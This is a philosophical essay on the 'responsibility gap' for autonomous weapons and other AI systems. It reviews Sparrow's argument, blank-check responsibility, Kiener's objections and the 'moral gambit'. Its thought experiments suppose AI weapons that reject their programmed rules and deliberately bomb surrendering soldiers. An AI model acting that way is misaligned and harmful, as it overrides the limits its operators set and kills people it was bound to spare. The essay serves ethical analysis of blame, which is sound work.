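# Naming a Person to Answer for Autonomous Systems: Proposals to Close the Responsibility Gap and the Objections to Them

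## What is the responsibility gap, and what would naming a person add?

A responsibility gap is a situation in which an autonomous system causes harm and no one is morally responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 in writing about machines that learn. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons out of a similar worry about responsibility. Replies range from denying that such gaps exist to blaming the machines themselves. Some propose naming a person, such as a commander, a doctor or an engineer, who accepts responsibility for what the system does or whom an institution makes responsible for it. In some of these proposals the person accepts responsibility before anything goes wrong, and in others afterwards.

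Three cases show where the responsibility gap arises. In the best known, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no malfunction, targeting error or confusion in the orders. The system had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the attack would frighten other enemy troops. A person who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, retell the story with a surrendering platoon.

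A diagnostic AI flags nothing suspicious in a patient's scan, the doctor relies on that result, and a tumour grows untreated for another year. An automated car with nobody at the controls hits and kills a pedestrian.

Suppose also that in each case everyone did their job. The engineers tested the system with due care and disclosed its limits, and nobody meant any harm or ran a reckless risk. Otherwise there would be no puzzle about whom to blame. A manufacturer that hid a known defect, for example, would be to blame because it was at fault, meaning that it acted wrongly without justification or excuse.

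### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions that a person must meet before anyone may blame them for something. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom and control. The knowledge condition requires that they adequately understood what they were doing and what might come of it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds both ideas at the core of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work on punishment and traces them to Aristotle.

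The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button in a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger but no idea what he was doing to Mary, and that seems to excuse him. The excuse fails if he is to blame for his ignorance, say because he threw away the operating booklet unread when the centre hired him. His blame for the broken arm then derives from that earlier choice.

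Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen to be blameworthy. Some think he must have believed that Mary might break an arm, while others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The disagreement matters a good deal for autonomous systems. A commander who launches an unpredictable weapon may never have thought of an attack on surrendering soldiers, yet know quite well that the weapon could hit people it should not. She lacks the knowledge that blame requires on the stricter view, but may have it on the looser one.

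### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. A man who burns his house down while using an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Responsibility goes with control in these cases because the operator knows from the specification what to expect.

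Learning machines upset this arrangement. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and repair any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it from outside. A system that keeps learning while in use is even harder to vouch for, because it improves by trial and error and its makers have to permit errors. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but nobody can use that proof to predict what a particular lift will do at a given moment. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to be justly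 held responsible. He thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines and wants moral practice and legislation to change instead.

Part of this argument applies only to systems that keep learning after release. If the makers of a diagnostic AI freeze it before a hospital installs it, it will not change from the version they tested. It is still hard to predict from tests how the network will handle a scan unlike those it has processed, but this difficulty is a matter of degree. Matthias sets statistical knowledge aside because it cannot rule out errors. This seems too hasty, since people blame drunk drivers, who know only that they have made a crash more likely.

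Sparrow turns a similar worry into an argument against using the weapons at all:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, its programmers do not bear that responsibility.
3. The commanding officer who ordered its use does not bear it either.
4. Nor does the machine.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

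The demand that someone be responsible rests partly on respect and partly on consequences. Sparrow argues that killing enemies with nobody responsible for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war and that nobody will be responsible for some deaths, but he objects to a weapon for which this is typically the case.

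Sparrow excludes the programmers on two grounds. First, if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. Second, the more a weapon learns from its experience and surroundings, the less its choices reflect its original program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. He excludes the machine because he thinks responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Restraining or destroying a robot would not punish it unless it suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy.

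The argument depends mostly on showing that the commander is not responsible, and she is the hardest person to exclude. Sparrow reports that armed forces would rather treat an autonomous weapon like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible if they do. He concedes that this analogy may be close enough if "autonomous" only means hard to predict. But an autonomous weapon in his sense selects its own targets, and the officer's orders influence the selection without determining it. He argues that, beyond some point, holding her responsible means blaming her for decisions she did not control. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real decisions without being morally responsible for them.

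The comparison with child soldiers helps Sparrow less than it seems to, because few people would excuse a warlord on the grounds that the child he armed picked the victim. They would blame him for arming the child. Sparrow also leaves it "somewhat mysterious" in what sense the weapon could have attacked a different target, so he gives no test for when a real weapon is autonomous enough that its commander is no longer responsible. Some philosophers deny that there is any such middle ground. Robillard, for example, argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that a weapon is either a moral agent or it is not.

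Champagne and Tonkens restate the problem as a dilemma in which it is irrational to blame a machine that cannot suffer and unfair to blame a person unrelated to the act. As Sparrow describes it, respect for the enemy is satisfied if somebody accepts responsibility for the killing or if others could hold somebody responsible for it. He focuses on the second condition and does not pursue the first. Proposals to name a person start from the first, and suggest that somebody can accept responsibility even where nobody else could fairly hold them responsible.

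### What the person would be accepting

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and a promise to accept it means little until we know which one is intended. Hart illustrated this with the story of a sea captain, quoted in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first use of "responsible" refers to the duties of his post, and the second means that he caused the loss. But causing a harm may not be enough to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion it causes.

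For the named person, four senses matter besides causation, and the missed tumour shows how they come apart.

The doctor has duties that come with her role. Suppose her hospital requires her to examine the scan herself, weigh the AI's report against the patient's symptoms and arrange any follow-up. She has these duties whether or not anything goes wrong, and she can perform all of them and still miss the tumour.

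Blameworthiness depends on what she did. If she had signed the report without opening the scan, the patient could rightly resent her. In the case described, she took proper care, so resentment would be misplaced.

Liability concerns what an institution may do to someone, such as punish them or make them pay. A legal system could make the hospital or its insurer compensate the patient even if nobody there deserves blame, and Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways a society spreads the cost of accidents. Punishing the doctor would be much harder to defend, because punishment, unlike compensation, normally presupposes that the person deserves it.

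Answerability is a moral obligation to explain a harm to those entitled to ask, and it may bring duties to apologise, follow up and prevent a repetition. (Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, for responsibility that concerns a person's evaluative judgments.) The patient may want to know why nobody saw the tumour and what the hospital will do differently. The doctor arguably owes her an answer even without having been at fault. So the hospital might have to pay and the doctor might have to explain, even when no one is to blame.

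Matthias opens his paper with two meanings of "responsible": that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, and that she is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment or gratitude. The gap argument is weaker for the first meaning. The doctor's lack of control is a strong reason not to resent her, but a much weaker reason for her to keep silent when the patient asks what happened.

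Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, suspect that further distinctions of this kind confuse the debate, because people first want someone to blame when a machine has done wrong. That may be true of the platoon's families. But compensating a patient, explaining to them what happened, and finding a culprit are three different things, so a proposal that secures one should not be credited with the others.

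### Deciding, supervising and accepting

A person can also have more or less control over the system itself. A human in the loop makes a decision that the system needs before it acts, such as an officer who must approve each strike. A human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene, like a safety driver who lets the car steer but can brake. People are out of the loop when the system acts with nobody deciding or watching.

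Sparrow granted that keeping a human in the loop would avoid the responsibility gap in the short to medium term. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which was to include robotic weapons, assured him that human operators would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow doubted that such a rule would last, because combat was speeding up beyond human reaction times, an enemy could jam the link between weapon and operator, and an army that dispensed with approval would have an advantage over one that kept it. He also pointed out that human approval can mean little. A fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe decides to fire, but relies on information from an AI that he has no time to check.

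Matthias thinks supervision from on the loop is impossible when the machine has better information than its supervisor, or when it handles too many variables too fast, as with a control system for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. The safety driver may likewise have too little time to use the brake pedal.

In a footnote, Matthias considers an idea close to naming a person, which is that a human expert could verify each of the machine's diagnoses and assume responsibility for them. The machine identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and his worry was false alarms, since the developers had tuned it to make missed cancers highly improbable. He rejects the idea because the machine was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, so anyone who could supply the expert would not need the machine. This objection is sound for a remote clinic but has less force in a hospital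 that has the expert and still wants the machine because it is faster or catches what the expert overlooks.

The footnote also has the expert both verify the diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, but a person can assume responsibility without verifying anything. Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of high military or political standing accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if this prior agreement is the person's only connection to the weapons' actions. The head of a car company could likewise accept responsibility for every vehicle in its fleet without being able to stop any of them. A proposal of this kind doesn't change who decides or who supervises, so it does nothing for the platoon once the aircraft has begun its attack. If it protects anyone, it does so by making people more careful about what they release, which is what Champagne, in *“Responsibility”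 Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, expects of companies that publicly accept real consequences.

Anyone who proposes to close the gap by acceptance must therefore defend two claims. The first is that the person really becomes responsible, in a sense the proposal specifies. A general's signature could make her liable to punishment under a rule to that effect and still leave her blameless for the platoon's deaths, so the gap in blame would remain. The second is that the arrangement is fair to both the general and the soldiers' families. The general may suffer for an attack she neither chose nor could have stopped, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the version that falls on holders of high office a form of scapegoating. The families are entitled to more than the name of someone who agreed to take the blame.

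## Can a commander accept blame in advance for whatever a weapon does?

Champagne and Tonkens think a commander can accept blame for whatever a weapon does if she agrees to it before the weapon acts. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Everyone knows who will pay a blank check, even though the signer doesn't know the amount. A general or a president would similarly accept blame without knowing what the weapons will do.

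Neither philosopher endorses such weapons. They argue only that if an army deploys them, someone can willingly and publicly accept responsibility for what follows, so Sparrow was too quick to conclude that nobody would be responsible. Their proposal covers only weapons that can reject their programmed rules and choose their own ends but cannot feel pain. They set aside suggestions to make such weapons obedient, since an obedient weapon would not raise the problem. They thought people were already responsible for what the semi-autonomous and remote-controlled weapons of the time did, because people program and activate them.

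### The argument for blank checks

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. At least one person must be responsible for every military action in a war.
2. Neither a fully autonomous weapon nor its programmers can bear this responsibility.
3. People can connect two things just by agreeing to connect them.
4. If a sufficiently senior person knows that the weapon makes its own decisions, and freely agrees to accept the blame for them, she connects herself to them in this way.
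5. Other people may then justly blame and punish her for what the weapon does.
6. If nobody is willing to agree, the army should not deploy the weapon.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Sparrow. To explain step 3, Champagne and Tonkens point out that the word "chair" stands for chairs only because people agree that it does. Because people create this kind of link, nobody could discover evidence for it as they could for a causal link. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, since a community can blame someone who had nothing to do with the harm. They argue that their proposal is fair because the person consents to take the blame.

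Step 5 is much harder to accept than step 3. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers use it that way, so their agreement settles what it refers to. But if the soldiers' families blame the general for the platoon's deaths, they normally think that she did something wrong, and no agreement can settle whether she did.

Accepting the blame would be a nonnegotiable condition of the general's office, and the prestige of the office would compensate her for the freedom she gives up. She would also receive the praise for anything good the weapons did, though Champagne and Tonkens concede that this is less intuitive. If the aircraft had spared the platoon without being ordered to, hardly anyone would admire the general for her mercy, and it is hard to see why an agreement should work better for blame than for praise.

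The commander's consent must be informed and free. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and whoever forced her is arguably responsible instead. Officers further down the chain of command could record whether they were following the order willingly. The two philosophers also consider a cynic's objection that someone new would sign after every atrocity. They reply that people learn from disasters, and that anyone so pessimistic about human behaviour has little reason to expect everyone to obey a ban.

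In step 6, they turn the proposal into a kind of test. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to halt the development of these weapons. This seems a sensible precaution, since the people who know a weapon best would presumably be slow to sign for a bad one, but it isn't a reliable test. An officer might refuse to sign for an aircraft that kills far fewer civilians than ordinary bombing because she would personally take the blame for its rare crimes, while a more ambitious colleague might sign for a much worse weapon.

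The 2015 paper is somewhat unclear about how the general accepts the blame. In some passages she accepts it when she takes office, and in others she accepts it by willingly deploying the weapon. If she signed years ago and a subordinate launched the aircraft while she slept, her agreement may be her only connection to the deaths. If she ordered the launch herself, she also made a decision that others could criticise even if she had signed nothing.

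### Do people already accept blame in this way?

Champagne and Tonkens name several practices in which they think people already do something similar, which would make the proposal less strange.

One is informed consent, such as a patient's agreement to take part in a medical experiment. They write that at least some responsibility then passes to the person who consented. This is partly right. A patient who consents to an operation gives up her right to complain if one of its known risks occurs, provided the surgeon operates properly. But that complaint was hers to give up. The general's acceptance of blame is supposed to give other people a complaint against her, and the soldiers' families have not consented to anything.

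In medical research, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* places responsibility for protecting participants on physicians and researchers, never on the participants, even if they have consented. This is a duty to protect people rather than blame for every bad outcome, but it falls on those who run the experiment and expose others to its risks. In war that would be the general, who has a duty to protect surrendering soldiers whether or not she has signed anything.

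Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to the example of a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do as part of her job, even if nobody can clearly trace how she caused it. This practice exists, but it isn't obvious that the captain accepts blame. Suppose she is asleep, as the roster requires, when a competent and well-trained officer runs the ship aground. The navy might relieve her of command under a rule she accepted with the post. Her colleagues could think the rule is good, because it makes captains train their officers carefully, and still think she did nothing wrong. The navy can also blame the officer, so the captain doesn't have to take the place of a missing culprit.

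They find the same idea in the military chain of command, citing the Canadian Armed Forces and the Nuremberg trials, where commanding officers were partly responsible for their troops' behaviour. But the legal doctrine of command responsibility holds superiors liable only for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, and a general whose only connection to the platoon is her signature may have committed no such failure.

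They also make a comparison with parents. They accept Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but point out that parents take responsibility for what their children do. They add that an explicit contract would make the link tighter. But parents sign no contract, so if the comparison works at all, it works without one. Parents also spend years shaping how a child behaves, and people mostly blame them for doing that badly. If a mother paid for a window that her well-brought-up son had broken, most people would find it unreasonable for the neighbour to go on resenting her.

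Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend the proposal to all autonomous robots and add further examples. People vouch for friends who are looking for work, and parents vouch for their grown children's mortgages. The mortgage is the most helpful of all these comparisons because the parent's signature creates a new claim. If a son stops paying, the bank can demand the money from his mother, which it could not have done without her signature. But the claim is for money, and nobody thinks she is guilty of defaulting on the loan.

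### Kiener's first dilemma: blame requires fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener raised two objections to blank checks in 2022, each in the form of a dilemma. One of them depends on the notion of fault, which for him covers failures to act as well as wrongful conduct. It goes like this:

1. It is appropriate to blame someone for a harm only if she was at fault.
2. Blank checks are supposed to close the gap in cases where nobody was at fault.
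3. A person does not become at fault by declaring that she accepts blame.
4. So if the commander was not at fault, her declaration cannot make it appropriate to blame her.
5. If she was at fault, it is appropriate to blame her whether or not she declared anything.
6. Her declaration is therefore either powerless or redundant.

Kiener defends the first premise by going through the main theories of blame. On some of them, blaming someone means making a negative moral judgment about her. On others, it means feeling resentment or anger toward her, and on T. M. Scanlon's, it means responding to the damage she has done to a relationship. If the person was not at fault, the judgment is false, the anger is out of place, and there is no reason to treat her differently. Without fault, Kiener adds, nothing would distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment. In an example he borrows from Bernard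 Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will probably feel dreadful, but nobody has grounds to blame him.

The premise is also fairly standard in work on military AI. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about civilian harm caused by teams of soldiers and machines, adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blameworthiness requires both faulty conduct and a significant causal contribution. Kiener supports the third premise with a comparison to hatred, saying that a man does not become a fitting object of it by announcing that he is one.

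Suppose the general signed when she took office, her predecessor bought the aircraft after careful testing, and everyone took due care on the day of the attack. The families may want to question her, and the government could dismiss her. But it is hard to say what the families would resent her for. Signing was not wrong in itself, and it did the platoon no harm. Kiener thinks the same goes for punishment, because a criminal conviction condemns the defendant and does not just record what happened. If a court sent this general to prison, it would be declaring that she had done wrong when she hadn't.

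### The reply from Champagne and Tonkens

In their 2023 paper, Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that most philosophers tie blame to fault, but they argue that "consensually-accepted indirect fault" is enough, especially when it is the only kind available. They now propose that nobody may activate an autonomous weapon until someone has vouched for it. The signatory doesn't decide what the weapon will do, but she makes its actions possible, since the attack would not have happened if she had refused.

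Kiener's objection survives this reply because it concerns fault, while the reply addresses causation. They treat his requirement as a "causality condition", which demands a causal connection between what a person did and the harm, and relax it so that merely activating the machine counts. But Williams's driver caused the child's death about as directly as anyone can, and he is still not to blame. The general may likewise have had a good justification for signing, however much they relax the demand for causation. An innocent person also doesn't become blameworthy because no one else is at fault.

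They also tell a story in two versions. In the first, someone else activates a robot, it kills innocent people, and a mob blames you. In the second, you activate the robot yourself after publicly promising to answer for anything terrible it might do, and the mob blames you when it kills. The blame seems far more justified in the second version, but that version adds both the activation and the promise. If you had activated the robot without promising anything, the mob would have at least as much reason to blame you, which suggests that people are reacting to the activation and not to the promise.

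They have a better answer in promising, though. They write that someone who vouches for a robot has promised a happy outcome, not merely hoped for one. A promise can put someone at fault for something otherwise blameless. A man who stays at home at noon has done nothing wrong unless he promised to meet a friend. So Kiener's third premise needs to be qualified somewhat, because a declaration can create a duty that a person is then at fault for breaching.

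This helps them only a little, however. If the man misses his friend because his train broke down, he owes her an apology and perhaps the price of her lunch, but she would be wrong to blame him. The general promised something she knew she could not ensure. If that was rash, the families can blame her for making a rash promise, which is a much smaller wrong than killing soldiers who had surrendered.

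One of Champagne and Tonkens's own examples supports the same conclusion. A parent hires a neighbour as a babysitter because she promises to be good, and the neighbour kills the child. Champagne and Tonkens observe that nobody would take the parent to court for the murder, and explain this by saying that the neighbour, unlike a robot, can be punished herself. But if the neighbour died before the trial, there would be nobody left to punish, just as with the aircraft, and still no court would try the parent for murder. The simplest explanation is that the parent did not commit the murder.

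### Kiener's second dilemma: strict criminal liability

To convict someone of a strict liability offence, the prosecution must prove that she did what the law prohibits, but not that she was blameworthy. Such a law could make the general liable whenever an autonomous weapon unlawfully killed someone while she was in charge.

Kiener thinks such a law would be unsuitable even before we consider the general's consent. Strict liability mostly covers minor offences, which are prohibited to help society run smoothly and carry little stigma, but bombing soldiers who have surrendered is a grave war crime. The law also tends to place the burdens of a dangerous activity on whoever benefits most from it. The general uses the aircraft to protect her soldiers and fight for her country, so she is probably not the main beneficiary, even if her office brings her prestige.

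Her consent might still make a difference. Strict liability seems unfair largely because it burdens people who had no real control over whether they would incur it, and a general who can refuse to sign has some control. Kiener replies that this isn't enough, because the general decides only once, on taking office, without knowing what harms she will be liable for. From then on she is in the same position as anyone else under strict liability. Champagne and Tonkens could make the arrangement fairer by letting her decide again later, but then she might decline, which would leave nobody liable for the weapon's acts and the responsibility gap open.

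This dilemma is easier to escape than the one about fault. Suppose nobody may launch the aircraft until someone has signed for that particular launch. The general then has a choice every time, and if she refuses, the aircraft stays on the ground and no gap opens. The 2015 paper already says that nobody should deploy the weapons if nobody will accept responsibility, and the 2023 paper makes vouching a condition of activation. This rule could answer Kiener's point about discretion, though Champagne and Tonkens do not use it that way.

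The rule does less to solve the other problems with strict liability. Signing for each launch does not help the general predict whether this aircraft will attack a surrendering platoon. If it does, convicting her of the massacre would still wrongly brand her a war criminal. A legislature could instead create a milder offence with a modest penalty, such as having authorised a weapon that went on to kill unlawfully. That might be defensible, but it would fall far short of blaming her for whatever the weapon does.

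### Was the general at fault for using the weapon?

Kiener's second premise looks more vulnerable than his first. Perhaps the general was at fault all along, because she chose to use a weapon she could not predict. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends roughly this view. A commander chooses whether to activate the weapon, so she has control. She knows it will operate on its own afterwards, so she can at least foresee that it may make errors. She therefore meets both the control and knowledge conditions, and others can blame her.

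Champagne and Tonkens make a similar point about what they call "known unknowns". Someone who activates an autonomous robot can't know that it will cause harm but should know that it could, so it makes sense to ask about negligence and undue risk. They also count as allies the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who hold that a properly trained commander can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that ends up unlawfully killing civilians. But on that view she is culpable because she decided to deploy the system, whether or not she declared anything beforehand.

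Foreseeing a possible harm also can't be enough to put her at fault. Surgeons know that their patients may die, and they are not at fault every time one does. *Bad, mad, and cooked* defines a person as reckless if she can foresee a harm and does nothing to prevent it, and as negligent if she does not consider the probable harmful consequences. By these definitions, a general who considered the risk, took precautions and had good reason to think the operation worth it would be neither.

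Whether the general is to blame therefore depends on the details of the case. If the aircraft had sometimes treated a white flag as a trick in exercises, and she sent it anyway against an army that was about to surrender, she would be at fault, and the families could blame her for the deaths. Kiener, following Marcus Schulzke, accepts that commanders are to blame if they send autonomous weapons into combat with badly formulated rules of engagement or without adequate precautions. Her signature might be evidence that she understood the risk, making it harder for her to plead ignorance later, but she would be just as blameworthy without it.

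Now suppose the tests had gone well, and the alternative was an artillery barrage that would probably have killed more people, including civilians. The general then seems to have made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly. She was not at fault, and signing to accept blame in advance cannot change that.

The question is harder if nobody could estimate the risk at all. This may be the most realistic assumption about a weapon that can reject its own rules, because its users could learn little from past tests about what it will decide next. One could argue that using such a weapon is always reckless. If so, someone is always to blame, and there is no responsibility gap for a blank check to close. We would then conclude, like Sparrow, that armies should not use these weapons, though for a different reason.

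Champagne has since objected to treating autonomous machines like other risky equipment. Huzeyfe Demirtas compares using a military AI to shooting an arrow into a war zone. If the soldier took all reasonable precautions and the arrow kills someone, he argues, she isn't responsible. Champagne replies that an arrow cannot make decisions, while an autonomous weapon can function exactly as it should and still decide to kill the wrong people. He prefers a comparison with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction. He asks whether we would be justified in holding a police officer responsible for where they go. This is a better comparison than the arrow, but it doesn't support the blank check, because an officer who knew about the cowboys and fired them in a crowded street would surely be to blame even if he hadn't accepted blame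 in advance.

Blaming the general for using the weapon has two further limits. First, she would be to blame for taking an unjustified risk, whereas the aircraft attacked the platoon deliberately. A human pilot who did that would be a murderer, but a reckless general is not, so nobody would be to blame for the decision to kill soldiers who had surrendered. Second, recklessness doesn't depend on the result. If two generals recklessly send identical aircraft and only one aircraft meets a surrendering platoon, both generals took the same risk, but only one would have to answer for deaths under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal. They accept that it involves this element of moral luck.

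If the general's decisions are what matter, it makes sense to have her record them in some detail. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", which draws on a medical precedent and would record the commander's deliberation before the weapon operates, while she still has time to think. The proposal also keeps the usual conditions for blame, including that she can reasonably foresee the consequences. Such a directive could say what the aircraft must do when soldiers lay down their weapons. If the general left that out, or approved the launch knowing that the aircraft could not comply, the families could point to something specific that she did wrong, rather than only to her blanket acceptance of blame.

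### Could she accept a penalty instead of blame?

The mortgage example suggests a more modest version of the proposal, in which the general agrees to accept certain consequences if the weapon misbehaves, such as resigning or forfeiting her rank or part of her pension. Nobody has to think that she did wrong, so Kiener's dilemma about fault doesn't arise. Her agreement also isn't redundant, because without it (or a rule to the same effect) she would be free to keep her post.

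In the platoon case, the general would leave office after the attack even though an inquiry had cleared her. The families would see that the army treats the deaths as serious enough to end a career. Whether this is a good policy depends partly on what the army loses by dismissing a competent officer who took every precaution. The policy is coherent, though, and it resembles what navies may be doing when they relieve captains of command.

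Champagne and Tonkens include some of these burdens in their proposal, which lists loss of office or rank, fines and imprisonment as punishments. Imprisonment is difficult to separate from condemnation, and it's doubtful that a court should imprison someone just because she agreed to it. Loss of office is much easier to separate from condemnation, so an army could keep that part and drop the rest.

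Champagne and Tonkens would probably not be satisfied with this. In 2023 they consider a system of restitution, in which victims receive compensation and nobody has to be punished, and say that it would bypass justice, because they want a person whom others can blame and punish. The "moral answerability" in their paper's title means more than an obligation to explain, which is what Kiener proposes in place of blame. In their view, a person who has made herself answerable becomes an appropriate target of blame once the robot does something bad.

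### Does consent make scapegoating fair?

Champagne and Tonkens say their proposal keeps the mechanism of scapegoating but removes its arbitrariness. In 2023 they developed this idea by asking who initiates the blame, and when. A community can blame someone after the harm, which makes her a scapegoat, or beforehand, which they call framing. A person can also take the blame herself, either after the harm, which makes her what they call a martyr, or beforehand, by issuing a blank check. They think only the blank check is just, and they reject a further option, pretending that the robot itself is to blame, as mock justice.

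Because the general volunteered, she can't complain, as a scapegoat can, that the community picked her and not someone else. The arrangement may well be fairer to her for that reason, but a fair way of choosing whom to blame doesn't make that person at fault. If five colleagues draw lots to decide which of them will confess to a mistake that none of them made, the loser still didn't make the mistake, even though she agreed to the procedure and can't complain about the result.

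In discussing martyrs, Champagne and Tonkens seem to accept that consent is not always enough to make someone responsible. If a Hollywood celebrity asked to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur, they write, a moral community should refuse, because the celebrity had no connection with it. They give two reasons why accepting blame in advance is different. The person who signs beforehand can still hope for a good outcome, so her motives are healthier, and the weapon will not operate unless she signs. The first reason concerns her character and has no bearing on whether she is to blame. The second depends on her power to stop the weapon. If she has that power and uses it badly, she is at fault in the ordinary way.

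Suppose the general signed when she took office but had no say over the launch, and the aircraft would have flown without her signature. She is like the celebrity except that she volunteered earlier. If the families learned this, they would probably want to know who did have a say.

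## Does voluntary, informed acceptance make the blame fair?

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technologies at Oxford, and Alexander Blanchard proposed that people who choose to design, develop or use an unpredictable weapon can and should also choose to accept responsibility for effects that nobody foresaw. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes that nothing unwanted will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does. Taddeo devotes a chapter to the same idea in *The ethics of artificial intelligence in defence* (2024).

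Taddeo and Blanchard forbid the gambit for lethal weapons, so it doesn't cover Sparrow's aircraft. Suppose instead that a major sends an autonomous drone to wreck enemy supply lorries in a depot at night. She has good reason to think the lorries are empty. The drone adapts as it goes, which is a key feature of autonomous weapons on Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. It follows a trail of warm engines out of the depot and hits an ambulance on a nearby road, and the driver loses a leg. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the major and the engineers have all taken proper care.

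### Meaningful and nominal responsibility

Taddeo and Blanchard want someone to bear "meaningful" moral responsibility for what the drone does. This has three requirements:

1. It is justified. The person acted intentionally, and her decisions or actions helped to cause what the weapon did.
2. It is fair. She had enough information and understanding of the situation to consider the alternatives before she decided.
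3. She can accept the blame or praise as an assessment of her own moral character, and not merely as a representative of the army.

They think an army must secure this kind of responsibility before it uses an autonomous weapon. Like Sparrow, they see this as a minimum of care for the people the weapon is used against. They also expect people who face blame to choose more carefully.

Taddeo and Blanchard call responsibility that comes with an office only nominal. The rules might name the defence minister as responsible for the ambulance even though none of her decisions led the drone there. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that people in high office in a democracy answer for some things they neither caused nor foresaw. But they think that blaming the minister in this way could make her a scapegoat and would deprive moral responsibility of much of its meaning.

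High rank can also mean that the person responsible lacks relevant knowledge. People traditionally hold commanders to a higher standard partly because they have access to more information. But a junior officer who knows the drone and the terrain may understand the risks better than her superiors, and details tend to get lost as information moves up the ranks, especially if the army uses such weapons routinely. Taddeo and Blanchard regard this as a practical problem that better reporting could solve.

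Their criticism is weaker when a senior officer has read the test results and approved the particular mission, because people would blame her for that decision rather than for her rank.

### How the gambit works

The obstacle to meaningful responsibility is unpredictability, which Taddeo and Blanchard attribute to a weapon's surroundings as well as its learning. They borrow the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators may have every reason to trust it and still not know how it will act, because they don't know what it will find in them. No one could test it against every possible combination of circumstances. Taddeo and Blanchard set negligence aside and focus on behaviour that follows correctly from how the system adapts but that nobody could have anticipated.

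They concede that it would be unjustified and unfair to ask the major to take responsibility for everything the drone might do. She didn't intend the attack on the ambulance, and no information would have let her foresee it. They therefore turn from attributing responsibility to accepting it:

1. The major understands how the drone works and knows that it may do something unexpected.
2. She and the army do their best to limit the harm it could cause.
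3. She is free to use the drone or not.
4. She decides to use it, and voluntarily accepts responsibility for whatever it does in this operation, whether or not anyone foresaw it.
5. Others may then blame her for the ambulance.

This is close to blank-check responsibility, but differs from the original 2015 version in several ways.

| | Blank-check responsibility | Moral gambit |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | Someone of high military or political standing | Everyone who intentionally takes part in designing, developing or using the weapon |
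| Can it come with a post? | Yes, as a condition of the office | No, and nobody may order it either |
| What connects the person to the harm | Her agreement can be enough | Her agreement, together with her own decisions about the weapon |
| What she accepts | Whatever the weapons do while she holds the office | Whatever the weapon does in a specific operation |
| Lethal weapons | Included | Excluded |

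Champagne and Tonkens moved closer to the gambit in 2023 by requiring someone to vouch for a robot before anyone activates it. Under their proposal, a general who will not sign a blank check still cannot have the job, whereas the gambit requires that the major be able to decline and remain a major.

Including designers and developers creates a problem that Taddeo and Blanchard do not resolve. The major knows where she is sending the drone, but the engineer who trained it to recognise vehicles finished her work years ago and may never hear of the depot, so she can hardly accept responsibility for that specific operation. She could accept responsibility for every operation in which an army ever uses the drone, but she would be doing so without knowing what those operations would be. Or she could accept responsibility only for how the drone performs under the conditions in its specification,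 but the unforeseen effects are largely the ones that fall outside those conditions.

### What does consent change?

Taddeo and Blanchard say that responsibility is meaningful only if it meets all three of their requirements. Before the major accepts anything, blaming her for the attack on the ambulance fails the first two, because she neither intended nor could have foreseen it. Her acceptance may satisfy the third. But it gives her no new information and doesn't change what she intended, so by their own standard the blame still seems neither justified nor fair.

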